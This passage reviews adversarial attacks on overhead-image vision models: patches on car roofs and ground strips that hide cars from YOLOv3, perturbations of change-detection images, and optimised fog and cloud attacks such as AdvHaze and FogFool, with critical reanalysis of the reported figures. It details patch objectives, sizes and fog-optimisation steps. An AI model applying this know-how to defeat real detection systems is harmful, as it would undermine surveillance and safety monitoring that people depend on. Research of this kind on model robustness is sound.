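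Attacking only the second image is closest to what someone on the ground could do, because the first image may predate the attack. Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Mengze Hao, Bo Dang and Yansheng Li that placed patches in the later image and disrupted the detection of changed buildings.

The attacks harmed the models' land-cover labels more than their maps of where change had occurred. When Yu and colleagues perturbed both images, the score for locating change fell by 23 to 32 per cent, while the score for labelling it fell by 85 to 90 per cent. An analyst could therefore see change in plausible places and have little reason to suspect that the labels were wrong.

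Ordinary disturbances lowered the naming score much less than the attack did. Random noise reduced it by at most 0.05 per cent on average, and shifting the images by up to one pixel reduced it by 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. The noise was a weak control because it was typically a quarter of the size that the attack's budget allowed, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. Yu and colleagues shifted only unattacked images, so the test does not show whether a small misalignment would also disable the attack, as it may have done with the helipad patch.

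Yu and colleagues computed each perturbation for the exact pair of images they tested it on. An attacker who had to choose a pattern before the second pass would not know that day's light or haze. Yu and colleagues' attacks are also digital, and they state that their tests do not represent natural corruption or the physical effects of taking an image.

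## Patches on cars in simulated weather, sunlight and shade

The fullest tests of overhead patches in bad weather and changing light used a car detector, YOLOv3, rather than a scene classifier. Du and colleagues designed patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, tested them in simulated weather, then printed them on paper and tested them in real sun and shade. Patches designed without accounting for weather kept about seven-eighths of their effect in the simulations. Outdoors, patches on the roofs of two cars worked about as well in shade as in sun, or better. Other teams' printed patches have had very different results, and it is still unclear whether attackers gain anything by designing patches for weather.

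### The patches and their objective

Du and colleagues took a YOLOv3 detector trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on 20,306 small aerial images from the Cars Overhead With Context dataset. They then photographed two sites for the attack, a side street from a height of 40 metres and a car park with about 400 spaces from 60 metres. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and had 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park for designing patches. Another 63 images of the street and 65 of the car park were kept for testing.

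The optimiser looked for the patch P that gave the lowest value of

L(P) = max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

S is the set of objectness scores for all the detector's candidate boxes in an image containing the patch. The first term is the highest of these scores, so at each step it reflects only one box, however many cars the image contains. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each colour in the patch to the nearest colour that a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is lower for smooth patterns.

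Du and colleagues tested patches on the car's roof and on the ground around it. The roof patch was a sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres. The ground patch was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid along three sides of the car so that the driver could park between them. They didn't design ground patches for the car park because the cars there stood too close together. Woo and Lee later repeated the digital tests on the side street and added a version with only two strips, one on each side of the car.

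These patches cover few pixels in overhead images. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the Cars Overhead With Context dataset, the roof patch covers about eight pixels by six, and a ground strip is barely more than one pixel wide. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof patch would shrink to about four pixels by three.

### The simulated weather

Du and colleagues added the weather after pasting the patch, with Automold, a tool made for pictures of roads. Besides a fog of blurred white circles, Woo and Lee use these filters:

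- Brightening multiplies the lightness of every pixel by a random factor between 1 and 2.
- Darkening multiplies it by a random factor between 0 and 1.
- Snow multiplies the lightness of the darker pixels by 2.5 and leaves the others alone.
- Rain draws pale grey streaks, blurs the image and reduces its lightness by 30 per cent.
- Autumn changes the hue of some areas.

Some of these effects are harsher or stranger than real weather. A tenth of the darkened images keep less than 10 per cent of their lightness and are nearly black. The snow filter can reverse the contrast within a patch, whereas real snow would cover it. If the filter's threshold is 100 on the 255-step scale, a pixel at 80 rises to 200 while a neighbouring pixel at 110 doesn't change. None of the filters casts a shadow across part of a car, and Woo and Lee list moving shadows as one of their test's omissions.

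### How much effect the patches lose

Du and colleagues designed their side-street and car-park roof patches without simulated weather. Adding weather to the test images lowered the average objectness reduction from 71.2 to 61.5 per cent in the side street and from 87.8 to 76.8 per cent in the car park.

The table compares the reductions for random control patches and for all the patches designed without weather. The clear-image figure comes first and the weather figure second. The last two columns show two ways of adjusting for the control.

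| Patch | Optimised (%) | Random control (%) | Difference (points) | Share of the control's remaining score removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, roof, side street | 71.2 → 61.5 | 29.0 → 30.3 | 42.2 → 31.2 | 59 → 45 |
| Du and colleagues, roof, car park | 87.8 → 76.8 | 51.3 → 29.4 | 36.5 → 47.4 | 75 → 67 |
| Du and colleagues, ground, side street | 81.4 → 70.6 | 22.0 → 29.1 | 59.4 → 41.5 | 76 → 59 |
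| Woo and Lee, roof, side street | 72.59 → 64.09 | 29.06 → 34.75 | 43.53 → 29.34 | 61 → 45 |
| Woo and Lee, ground, three strips | 85.51 → 78.02 | 20.65 → 10.73 | 64.86 → 67.29 | 82 → 75 |
| Woo and Lee, ground, two strips | 67.43 → 62.43 | 15.66 → 28.49 | 51.77 → 33.94 | 61 → 47 |

With the control subtracted, the pattern's own contribution for the side-street roof patch in the first row falls by about a quarter in bad weather, twice the loss in the raw figures. In the car park, the contribution rises, as if bad weather had made the attack more effective.

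That rise comes largely from subtracting the effect of random patches. On clear images of the car park, random patches removed 51.3 per cent of the score, leaving only 48.7 per cent for the optimised pattern to remove. The pattern removed 36.5 of those 48.7 points, or 75 per cent. In weather, random patches left 70.6 per cent of the score, and the pattern removed 47.4 of those points, or 67 per cent.

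Measured as a share in this way, the pattern's effect falls in all six rows, to between 73 and 92 per cent of its clear-image value. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over many cars. But the unpatched score cancels out, which is useful because neither paper makes clear whether that score in the weather test comes from the clear image or the weathered one.

The controls are not very stable. In simulated weather, random ground strips lowered the scores by 29.1 per cent in Du and colleagues' test and by 10.73 per cent in Woo and Lee's, although both used the same street and strip size. Averaging over many random patterns would give a steadier control.

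The effect of covering part of the target also varies between detectors and measures. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, placed patches of random noise on aircraft and measured the average precision of ten detectors, counting the detections in clean images as 100 per cent. Average precision with the noise ranged from 76 to 97 per cent. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared optimised roof decals with an ordinary printed design of the same size. For their four vehicle detectors, the ordinary design accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the optimised decals' apparent success.

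Woo and Lee also measured mean average precision. Weather alone lowered it from 56.22 to 34.15 per cent on unpatched images. With the roof patch designed without weather, the detector was close to useless in both conditions, scoring 5.98 per cent in clear images and 7.07 per cent in weather. Compared with unpatched images in the same condition, the patch cut precision by 89 per cent in clear images and 79 per cent in weather. The three ground strips cut it by 87 and 72 per cent.

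Fog makes up only about a seventh of Woo and Lee's weather test, so the loss of effect in fog may be much larger than the averages show. In the extreme case, their roof patch could have kept its full effect under the other six settings but achieved a reduction of only 13 per cent in fog.

### The dispute over weather augmentation

Du and colleagues found that weather augmentation made their patches weaker. In the side street, their roof patch reduced objectness by 60.2 per cent on clear images and 55.8 per cent in simulated weather when trained with augmentation, compared with 71.2 and 61.5 per cent without it. In the car park, the reductions were 85.6 and 69.3 per cent with augmentation, compared with 87.8 and 76.8 per cent without it. They called the result curious and left it for future work. Five years later, Woo and Lee also found that weather augmentation made patches weaker.

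However, Woo and Lee's own precision figures support the opposite conclusion. In this table, lower precision and higher objectness reduction both indicate a stronger attack.

| Placement | Weather used in design | Precision, clear (%) | Precision, weather (%) | Objectness reduction, clear (%) | Objectness reduction, weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | No | 5.98 | 7.07 | 72.59 | 64.09 |
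| Roof | Yes | 4.10 | 6.38 | 53.76 | 54.44 |
| Ground, three strips | No | 7.46 | 9.52 | 85.51 | 78.02 |
| Ground, three strips | Yes | 4.93 | 6.57 | 79.37 | 71.80 |
| Ground, two strips | No | 10.85 | 13.50 | 67.43 | 62.43 |
| Ground, two strips | Yes | 5.54 | 12.28 | 66.46 | 59.36 |

The augmented patch is stronger when measured by precision and weaker when measured by objectness, for every placement and in both clear images and simulated weather. Woo and Lee base their conclusion on objectness, arguing that it is the signal the patch was designed to suppress, while precision also depends on detection thresholds, how the detector merges overlapping boxes, and how well each box fits its car. That is a good reason to report objectness, but precision is more useful to an attacker who wants cars to disappear from the detector's output.

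An invented example shows how the two measures can rank patches differently. Ten cars each have a score of 0.9. Patch A lowers eight of the scores to 0.05 and leaves two at 0.9, an average reduction of 76 per cent. Patch B lowers all ten to 0.4, an average reduction of 56 per cent. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds two cars with patch A and none with patch B. Patch B also does better on the objective that Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee used to optimise their patches, because its highest remaining score is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for patch A. The augmented patches may have been more like B, but neither paper reports the scores of individual cars in enough detail to check.

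The objectness result is also odd because the augmented patches did worse even in the simulated weather they were designed for. The optimiser could have arrived at the same pattern as it did without weather, which would have scored better. Either the search stopped at a poor pattern, or it found one that was better by the objective but worse by the reported average. Either way, the result does not show that preparing for weather is useless in principle.

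Woo and Lee favour an explanation based on how the patch is optimised. Fog, rain and large brightness changes alter edges and colours throughout the image, so the gradients from successive images change the patch in conflicting ways. Blur and haze also hide the patch, which weakens the signal to the optimiser. If they are right, averaging the gradient over more images at each step, or using milder weather, might help.

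Du and colleagues noticed that the augmented patches looked dimmer than the others and suggested that optimisation had adapted them to changes in brightness. Clipping may be part of the reason. When the filter doubles the lightness of an image, everything in the upper half of the scale turns white, so a vivid pattern loses contrast that a dim one would keep. In all the other conditions, though, the dim pattern would have less contrast.

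A badly chosen smoothness weight does not seem to explain why weather augmentation gave weaker results, at least for the ground patch. Woo and Lee varied the weight on total variation from 0 to 40 for their weather-augmented strips. The best objectness reductions were 80.79 per cent in clear images and 71.80 per cent in weather, compared with 85.51 and 78.02 per cent for the strips designed without weather.

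The same test suggests that smoother patches lose less in weather. When weather was added, the reduction fell from 80.79 to 71.32 per cent for a patch with a smoothness weight of 1, but rose from 47.19 to 53.23 per cent for one with a weight of 40. Blur in the rain and fog filters should favour smooth patterns. But the reduction also rose, from 33.18 to 36.76 per cent, for the patch with no smoothness term, so weak patches may lose less whether or not they are smooth. The smoothest patch was much less effective in weather than the moderately smooth ones, so an attacker would have no reason to choose it.

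The precision figures are uncertain because they come from three pairs of patches, each tested twice, and the gaps are mostly between one and three percentage points. Repeating the design of a patch from a different random start can change the result noticeably. When Shrestha and colleagues ran the same optimisation three times, the decal's success against one model ranged from 12.7 to 17.2 per cent. Du and colleagues calculated average precision for their patches and report that it favoured leaving weather out, so two nearly identical experiments gave conflicting results on precision.

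Two papers on camouflage that covers a whole vehicle assume the opposite. *RAUCA* (2024) states that adding varied weather to the design images "notably boosts attack robustness", and credits this to Athalye and colleagues' work on expectation over transformation, which varied brightness but did not include fog. *RAUCA* uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to vary the height of the sun and the density of the fog around a car.

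Its follow-up, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), corrected a flaw in the first dataset's sun angles. That dataset had placed the sun at 90 and 30 degrees below the horizon and at 30 and 90 degrees above it. CARLA's scenes are equally dark whenever the sun is below the horizon, so two of the four settings had the same lighting. The new dataset of 32,768 images keeps one night setting and has three others with the sun 10, 45 and 90 degrees above the horizon.

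The camouflage results in these papers and the patch results could both be correct. CARLA calculates how sunlight falls on the car's surface, whereas Automold edits a finished image. Camouflage also covers the whole vehicle, a far larger area than a patch on the roof, so more of the pattern may remain visible in fog.

Designing each patch for one kind of weather, and repeating each design from several random starts, could settle the dispute for overhead patches. With the seven-way mixture, a single pattern has to work in near-darkness, reversed contrast and fog, which is harder than anything a real attacker is likely to need. A patch designed only for thin haze might do well in those conditions.

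### Printed patches in sun and shade

Du and colleagues printed only patches designed without weather augmentation, because these had done better in the digital tests. The table lists objectness score ratios for stationary cars with roof patches. A lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Scene | Car | Sun | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 |
| Side street | White | 0.285 | 0.197 |
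| Car park | Grey | 0.509 | – |
| Car park | White | 0.746 | – |
| Car park | Blue | – | 0.208 |

In the side street, the patch worked equally well in sun and shade on the grey car, but better in shade on the white car. This result is encouraging for an attacker, since the patch's design allowed for brightness changes of only a tenth of the full scale. The camera's exposure settings may have compensated for part of the difference in light.

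The baselines are short, though. The unpatched footage of the side street totals 526 frames, or 21 seconds, across both cars and both lighting conditions. If the detector was less sure of the white car in shade even without a patch, and the baseline came partly from sunlit frames, some of the apparent gain in shade would be due to the shade itself.

The car park tests don't help compare sun with shade, because each car stood in only one kind of light. The blue car in shade has by far the lowest ratio, but the detector's confidence for that car was also visibly lower before the attack, and a car detected with low confidence may be easier to hide. Shade, paint colour and body shape could each explain the low ratio.

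Location made more difference than light. In sunshine, the ratio for the grey car was twice as high in the car park as in the side street, and for the white car it was 2.6 times as high. The camera was higher in the car park, and Du and colleagues had designed a separate patch for each place, so the camera's distance and the patch's design could both have contributed.

The physical tests included no random control patches. In the digital tests on clear images, random roof patches left about 71 per cent of the score in the side street and 49 per cent in the car park. The printed patches in the side street lowered the score much further, to ratios between 0.197 and 0.285. The two sunlit cars in the car park had ratios of 0.509 and 0.746, no better than with the digital random patches, so the printed pattern on them may have had no more effect than any sheet of paper of the same size.

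Movement had a modest effect. When the cars moved through sun and shade in the side street, the roof patches had ratios of 0.343 on the grey car and 0.286 on the white one. Ground patches did worse than roof patches on stationary cars in the sun, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748, although they had been stronger in the digital tests. Woo and Lee suggest this is because ground strips depend on an exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, while a roof patch stays on its car.

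Woo and Lee's paper also contains a table of physical results, but these come from Du and colleagues' trial. The caption credits Du and colleagues, and the table repeats all eleven of their ratios. Woo and Lee's frame totals, 5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park, are the sums of Du and colleagues' patched and unpatched frames. The sun and shade results therefore all come from one set of videos of three cars.

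### Other printed patches seen from above

Adversarial patches failed in a full-size trial in the Mojave Desert in California. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, fixed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone filmed 22 sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. The patches were meant to attract false detections and suppress real ones nearby, but the researchers tested them on four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector and found no frame in which a patch worked.

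Bright sun caused glare on the Jeep, and its wheels threw up clouds of dust. Hartnett and colleagues mention lighting as a possible cause of the failure, but they mainly suspect scale. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, so it would be 48 metres wide on the ground. They printed it 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect.

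Phone photographs partly support both explanations. In close-ups of the patches alone, the detector reported many objects that weren't there, but in a photograph of the patches on the Jeep, it reported none within the patches. Both the scale and the light differed between the photographs, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Du and colleagues had avoided the scale problem by pasting each patch at roughly its real size into photographs of the place they meant to attack, and had also varied its brightness during design. Hartnett and colleagues used random resizing for only one of their patches and did not vary brightness. Their result shows how easily a patch can fail outdoors, but it is weak evidence that strong sunlight stops a patch of the right size from working.

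Patches around model aircraft have survived changes of light better. *CBA* (2023) describes printed backgrounds that surround 1:400 scale aircraft without covering them. In photographs taken under several kinds of lighting, the detector did not correctly recognise any of the protected aircraft with a confidence above 0.2. Patches of the same size and position from an earlier method hardly changed the detections, so covering the ground does not explain the result. The paper shows example pictures from the lighting test but does not measure the light or give a score for each condition. A patterned background is much larger relative to its target than a sheet on a car roof, which may make it less sensitive to light.

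The background can affect how well a patch works, as well as the light. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) tested two-centimetre patches on the roof of a model car, photographed to imitate the view from a drone at 30 to 60 metres. On grass, a patch coloured to match the ground reduced the detector's mean average precision to 27.4 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for an earlier type of patch that was stronger in digital tests. A trial that moves a car from a sunny lawn to a shaded road changes both the background and the light.

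The most careful comparison of times of day is a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, who rendered a city in clear weather in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and placed decals on vehicles seen from 19 to 63 metres up. Their main model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and an attack counted as successful if the model no longer located the vehicle properly. The decal succeeded on 17.4 per cent of vehicle views in the morning, 11.8 per cent at midday and 10.8 per cent in the evening. An ordinary design of the same size had almost no effect on this model, so the optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the success.

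Height had a much larger effect than the time of day. When the camera looked almost straight down, success fell from 69.1 per cent below 30 metres to 3.6 per cent above 50 metres. The differences between times of day may not be reliable, because the test views show only three vehicles.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles under three lighting conditions, indoors and on a driveway. They took each pair of photographs, with and without the decal, from the same position and seconds apart, so the light and exposure were almost the same. Of the 24 pairs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range, and the decal did not hide the vehicle in any of them. The true success rate at those heights could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The decal hid the vehicle in one of the other three pairs, which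 were taken closer, at simulated heights below the range. With only one success, the trial can't show whether the decal works better in one kind of light than in another.

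## Fog and cloud used as the attack

An attacker can use simulated weather as the perturbation, computing a fog or cloud that makes the classifier err and blending it into the image file. When the attacker has access to a scene classifier's parameters, this works on nearly every image. Zhuang and colleagues also report that their fog fools networks that were not used to compute it more often than pixel attacks do, and better withstands compression and smoothing. But they did not run ordinary fog through the same tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the optimised pattern. None of the fog and cloud studies tested its attack under a second weather condition.

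### Early fog and haze attacks

Some computed textures cause many errors without optimisation. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, drew 1,000 random patterns of Perlin noise and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 16 brightness steps. The network Inception v3 misclassified 22.3 per cent of the photographs without the noise and 57.7 per cent with the median pattern. Ordinary random noise of the same strength raised the figure only to about 27 per cent. With one of the Perlin patterns, five networks misclassified between 46 and 87 per cent of the images.

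Co and colleagues passed the smooth noise through a sine function, which turned it into sharp bands that did not look like fog. On most of the networks, thinner bands tended to cause more errors, so natural-looking fog may be much less harmful. Still, most cloud and fog attacks on overhead images start from Perlin noise or similar noise, so they need a test with the unoptimised pattern.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, optimised fog to fool image classifiers. They generated the fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid with a cloudy texture by repeatedly averaging neighbouring values and adding random offsets. The attack adjusts the algorithm's parameters to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label. They report that randomly drawn fog affected classifiers very little, while optimised fog caused confident errors.

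AdvHaze, a 2021 attack by Gao and colleagues, uses the haze equation to add haze to a photograph. A separate network estimates the distance to each part of the photograph. Airlight starts at 0.9 and scattering strength β at 0.1, and ten gradient steps of 0.01 then adjust both values at each pixel. A filter keeps both values smooth across the image, and all three colour channels share the same airlight value at each pixel so that the haze stays grey.

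Ten steps can move β anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If the starting haze has t = 0.5, the final t could in principle be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, and a surface with a clear-air brightness of 0.2 could appear at anything from 0.2 to about 0.73. The filter narrows this range, but it is still far wider than the rival attacks' ten brightness steps.

The uniform version of AdvHaze is a rough control for the effect of haze itself. On ImageNet it fooled unseen networks on 2.0 to 7.4 per cent of images, compared with 19.6 to 46.2 per cent for the version that varies across the image. Most of the errors on unseen networks therefore came from the optimised shape. But the haze did not consistently outperform pixel attacks. MI-FGSM, the basic iterative attack with momentum, did better in 9 of the 12 pairings of networks on ImageNet, while the haze did better in 7 of 12 on a smaller set of 1,000 photographs.

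### An adversarial cloud with a plain-cloud control

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, extended the use of cloud as an attack to overhead images and measured the effect of ordinary cloud separately. Salient object detection marks the pixels of the most conspicuous objects in an image, such as ships or buildings. This task differs from scene classification, so the figures do not apply directly to classifiers.

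The attack of Sun and colleagues forms a cloudy image by

Î = I · E · (1 − M) + M

I is the clear image, M is a cloud mask built by adding random noise at several scales, and E is an exposure map that starts at 1 everywhere. When E is 1, the formula is the haze equation with t = 1 − M and an airlight of 1. Ten gradient steps then change M by at most 0.03 and E by at most 0.06 to increase the detector's errors. A second network, trained to distinguish ordinary synthetic clouds from adversarial ones, penalises changes that look unnatural.

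The researchers computed the clouds using a network called DAFNet and tested them on three others. The table gives the F-measure, which combines the share of object pixels a network finds with the share of its marked pixels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Network | Clear | Ordinary cloud | Adversarial cloud | Loss from cloud | Further loss from optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFNet (attacked) | 0.9049 | 0.8253 | 0.2572 | 0.0796 | 0.5681 |
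| BasNet | 0.8071 | 0.7270 | 0.6396 | 0.0801 | 0.0874 |
| U2Net | 0.7890 | 0.6170 | 0.5504 | 0.1720 | 0.0666 |
| RRNet | 0.9086 | 0.8345 | 0.7484 | 0.0741 | 0.0861 |

The optimisation caused 88 per cent of the total loss on DAFNet, but ordinary cloud caused between 46 and 72 per cent of it on the three unseen networks. Comparing the adversarial cloud only with clear images would therefore make the attack look about twice as effective as it was on unseen networks, and more than three times as effective on U2Net.

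Sun and colleagues also ran five rival attacks (FGSM, PGD and three variants of FGSM) on images that were already cloudy, limiting the changes to 8 brightness steps. All five lowered the scores of all three unseen networks further than the adversarial cloud did. On BasNet, for example, they left F-measures between 0.49 and 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the adversarial cloud.

The limits in this comparison are similar. A change of 0.03 in the mask shifts a dark pixel by about 8 brightness steps, and the exposure map can shift a bright, cloudless pixel by up to about 15. The adversarial cloud's advantage was that its images looked more like ordinary cloudy ones. They scored 0.88 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the pixel attacks.

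### Searching for a cloud without gradients

The attack in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* needs no access to the classifier's parameters. The attacker sends cloudy images to the classifier, reads the probability it gives each label, and looks for a cloud that changes the predicted label.

To search directly over Perlin noise at the five scales used, the attacker would have to set about 11,400 numbers. A generator network, trained on 5,000 random sets at each scale, reduces these to 52. The attacker also chooses five weights for mixing the scales and one value for the cloud's thickness. At its densest point, the cloud makes up between 10 and 65 per cent of the blended image.

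The search uses differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions. It begins with 100 random clouds. To make a new candidate, it takes the parameters of one cloud, adds half the difference between two others, and mixes the result with an existing cloud. The new cloud replaces the existing one if it has a lower value of

probability of the true label + 0.25 × mean squared change in the pixels

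The second term only weakly limits changes to the image. Changing every pixel by 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, adds 0.01 to the total, as much as one percentage point of probability does.

With up to 3,000 queries per image, the cloud attack succeeded on 90.72 per cent of UC Merced images and 94.73 per cent of NWPU-RESISC45 images, averaged over eight classifiers. Successful attacks needed an average of 207 queries on UC Merced and 149 on NWPU-RESISC45. Square Attack, which searches for coloured blocks and stripes within a limit of about 13 brightness steps, succeeded more often, on 98.74 and 99.81 per cent of images, with averages of 229 and 98 queries. The cloud's main advantage is again that it looks natural.

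The query counts suggest that many of these attacks involved little evolution. The paper counts queries as the number of rounds times the population of 100, so a success in the first round should count as 100 queries and any later success as at least 200. An average of 149 on NWPU-RESISC45 then means that at least half of the successes came in the first round. For AlexNet, where the average was 125, the share is at least three-quarters. The first round contains only random clouds and combinations of them, before the search has selected any.

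Choosing the best of many random clouds can be effective even if each cloud is nearly harmless. If each cloud independently had a 2 per cent chance of fooling the classifier, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 100 clouds would succeed. The paper gives no success rate for a single random cloud. The missing rate matters more when the attacker cannot query the target. Clouds found on one network fooled another on an average of 41 per cent of UC Merced images and 59 per cent of NWPU-RESISC45 images, but ordinary clouds would have caused some of those errors.

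### How FogFool works

FogFool, a 2026 attack by Zhuang and colleagues, combines Perlin noise with gradients, so the attacker needs the parameters of at least one network.

The Perlin noise algorithm lays a square grid over the image and assigns a random arrow to each grid point. For each pixel, it takes the offset from each of the four surrounding grid points and calculates its dot product with that point's arrow. The dot product is large when the offset and arrow point the same way. The algorithm then blends the four results, using weights that vary smoothly with the pixel's position.

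A pixel in the middle of a square with sides of length 1 has an offset of (0.5, 0.5) from the lower left corner. If the arrow at that corner is (1, 0), the dot product is 0.5. If the other three corners give 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the pixel's value is the average of all four, 0.25. Away from the middle, nearer corners get more weight, set by the function 6s⁵ − 15s⁴ + 10s³, where s is the position across the square from 0 to 1. This function is flat at both ends, so no seams appear along the grid lines.

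One such layer looks too simple for fog, so FogFool sums six. Each has a grid twice as fine as the one before and half the weight, so the result has broad banks of fog with some small detail. This is the starting fog mask C, with values from 0 to 1.

The attack mixes the mask with white to make the fog layer F, and then blends F with the scene x:

F = 0.8C + 0.2

x′ = 0.6F + 0.4x = 0.48C + 0.12 + 0.4x

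Where C = 0.5, the dark roof from the earlier example, at 0.2, becomes 0.44, a change of 61 brightness steps.

The attack then repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Calculate the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to C.
2. Divide the gradient by its average size and add it to a running total, which provides momentum.
3. Move each value of C by 1/255 in the direction of the total's sign, or in the opposite direction for a targeted attack based on the target label's loss.
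4. Keep C between 0 and 1, and smooth it with a narrow blur.

Because x′ depends linearly on C, the gradient for C is 0.48 times the gradient for the image's pixels. FogFool is therefore close to running MI-FGSM on an already foggy image and smoothing after each step. The fog mask also has a separate value for each colour channel, so the attack can tint the fog slightly, which AdvHaze does not allow.

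The smoothing preserves broad patterns better than fine ones. The blur has a standard deviation of only 0.7 pixels, but the attack applies it 20 times. If every step added the same striped pattern, stripes repeating every 30 pixels would build up to about 18 steps' worth of change. Stripes repeating every 8 pixels would reach about 6, and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard would almost vanish.

### The size of the optimised change

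Zhuang and colleagues set no explicit perturbation budget for FogFool, but the settings imply one for the optimised part. Twenty steps of 1/255 can change C by at most 20/255. The blending weights of 0.6 and 0.8 reduce this to at most 9.6/255 in the final image, compared with the same fog smoothed but not optimised. This limit excludes the fog underneath, which makes up 60 per cent of the image and can change a pixel by far more, as it does on the dark roof.

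The limit of 9.6 steps is close to the 8 steps of many pixel attacks, but the scene behind the fog has only 40 per cent of its contrast. For the linear classifier discussed earlier, ignoring the offset from the fog's brightness, changing this scene by 9.6 steps has the same effect as changing the clear one by 9.6/0.4 = 24 steps. The fog therefore gives the optimised pattern more influence, even if the fog alone causes few errors.

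The paper does not give the rival attacks' budgets, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison is fair. If the rivals had 8 steps on clear images, FogFool had about three times their effective budget by this linear estimate. An experimenter could compare the methods fairly by starting PGD from the same foggy image, with a limit of 9.6 steps. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the pixel attacks transferred better.

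FogFool's success rises quickly over the first iterations and levels off at about 20. Each extra iteration also allows a larger change to C, so the rise could come from a better search, the larger allowed change, or both.

### Success on known networks

When the attacker knew the classifier, FogFool succeeded on 96.79 per cent of UC Merced images and 99.96 per cent of NWPU-RESISC45 images, averaged over eight networks. On the same datasets, AutoAttack succeeded on 99.81 and 100 per cent, and PGD on 99.77 and 99.97 per cent. FogFool's targeted attacks succeeded on 97.67 and 99.93 per cent.

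The targeted attack had a higher success rate on UC Merced than the untargeted one. This is odd, because any image given a chosen wrong label also counts as misclassified, so an ideal untargeted attack would do at least as well. On ResNet101, the targeted attack succeeded 99.25 per cent of the time and the untargeted one 96.25 per cent. The untargeted search evidently missed some fog patterns that would have worked, so the 96.79 per cent rate understates how often this kind of fog can cause misclassification.

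Ordinary fog would seldom make a classifier output a label chosen in advance, so the high targeted success rates show that attacks on networks the attacker knows succeed mainly because the fog is optimised.

### Success on unseen networks

To test transfer across models, Zhuang and colleagues computed the fog using ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 together, then tried it on five other networks. Of the other attacks, TI-FGSM did best on average. It also tends to produce smooth patterns, because it blurs the gradient before taking its sign. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

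| Unseen network | FogFool, UC Merced | TI-FGSM, UC Merced | FogFool, NWPU-RESISC45 | TI-FGSM, NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.20 | 19.41 | 74.64 | 48.44 |
| VGG16 | 41.84 | 40.56 | 76.13 | 73.67 |
| ResNet101 | 56.75 | 61.75 | 89.13 | 86.96 |
| DenseNet201 | 56.52 | 62.40 | 91.31 | 87.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.61 | 68.89 | 87.49 | 84.63 |
| Average | 51.58 | 50.60 | 83.74 | 76.25 |

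On UC Merced, FogFool's average lead is one percentage point, or about four images per network, and without AlexNet, TI-FGSM leads by 58.4 per cent to 53.4. On NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool leads on every network, but excluding AlexNet shrinks its average lead from 7.5 points to 2.8. The test set there has about 6,000 images, so even the smaller lead is unlikely to be due to chance, though unequal budgets could easily explain it.

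AlexNet is the oldest of the five networks and has a much simpler design than the three used to compute the fog. Pixel attacks might transfer poorly to it because it responds to different fine detail. AlexNet might also perform unusually badly in fog of any shape, in which case the optimised pattern would explain less of the attack's success. Its accuracy on the same images in ordinary fog of the same density would help to decide between these explanations.

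Zhuang and colleagues explain the transfer by comparing how attacks change the internal features of different networks. They use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the changes in two networks match closely and 0 when they are unrelated. On NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool's average CKA was 0.449, compared with 0.382 for the rival attack TI-FGSM. On UC Merced, FogFool averaged 0.3944, nearly the same as the 0.3942 for another rival, VNI-FGSM.

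On NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool fooled AlexNet far more often than TI-FGSM did, but its CKA value was slightly lower (0.210 against 0.217), so CKA does not explain that result. Ordinary fog might also produce similar feature changes in many networks, because it reduces contrast and adds brightness in the images they all receive. A high CKA value therefore does not show that the networks share a response to the optimised pattern in particular.

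### How much the fog contributes

The transfer results do not include a score for unoptimised fog. The closest substitute is the curve for ordinary fog, which shows that most of the eight networks kept over 90 per cent of their accuracy at the density used for the attack. For those networks, fog alone would cause errors on roughly 10 per cent of images or fewer, far below the transfer rates of 42 to 91 per cent. So fog alone probably does not cause most of the errors on unseen networks.

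This estimate is rough because the curve averages UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45, so the loss on one of them could be larger, and "most" does not rule out a network that copes badly with fog. The estimate also doesn't separate the optimised pattern's own effect from the extra influence it gains because fog has weakened the scene. Either the pattern or the fog alone might fool few unseen networks.

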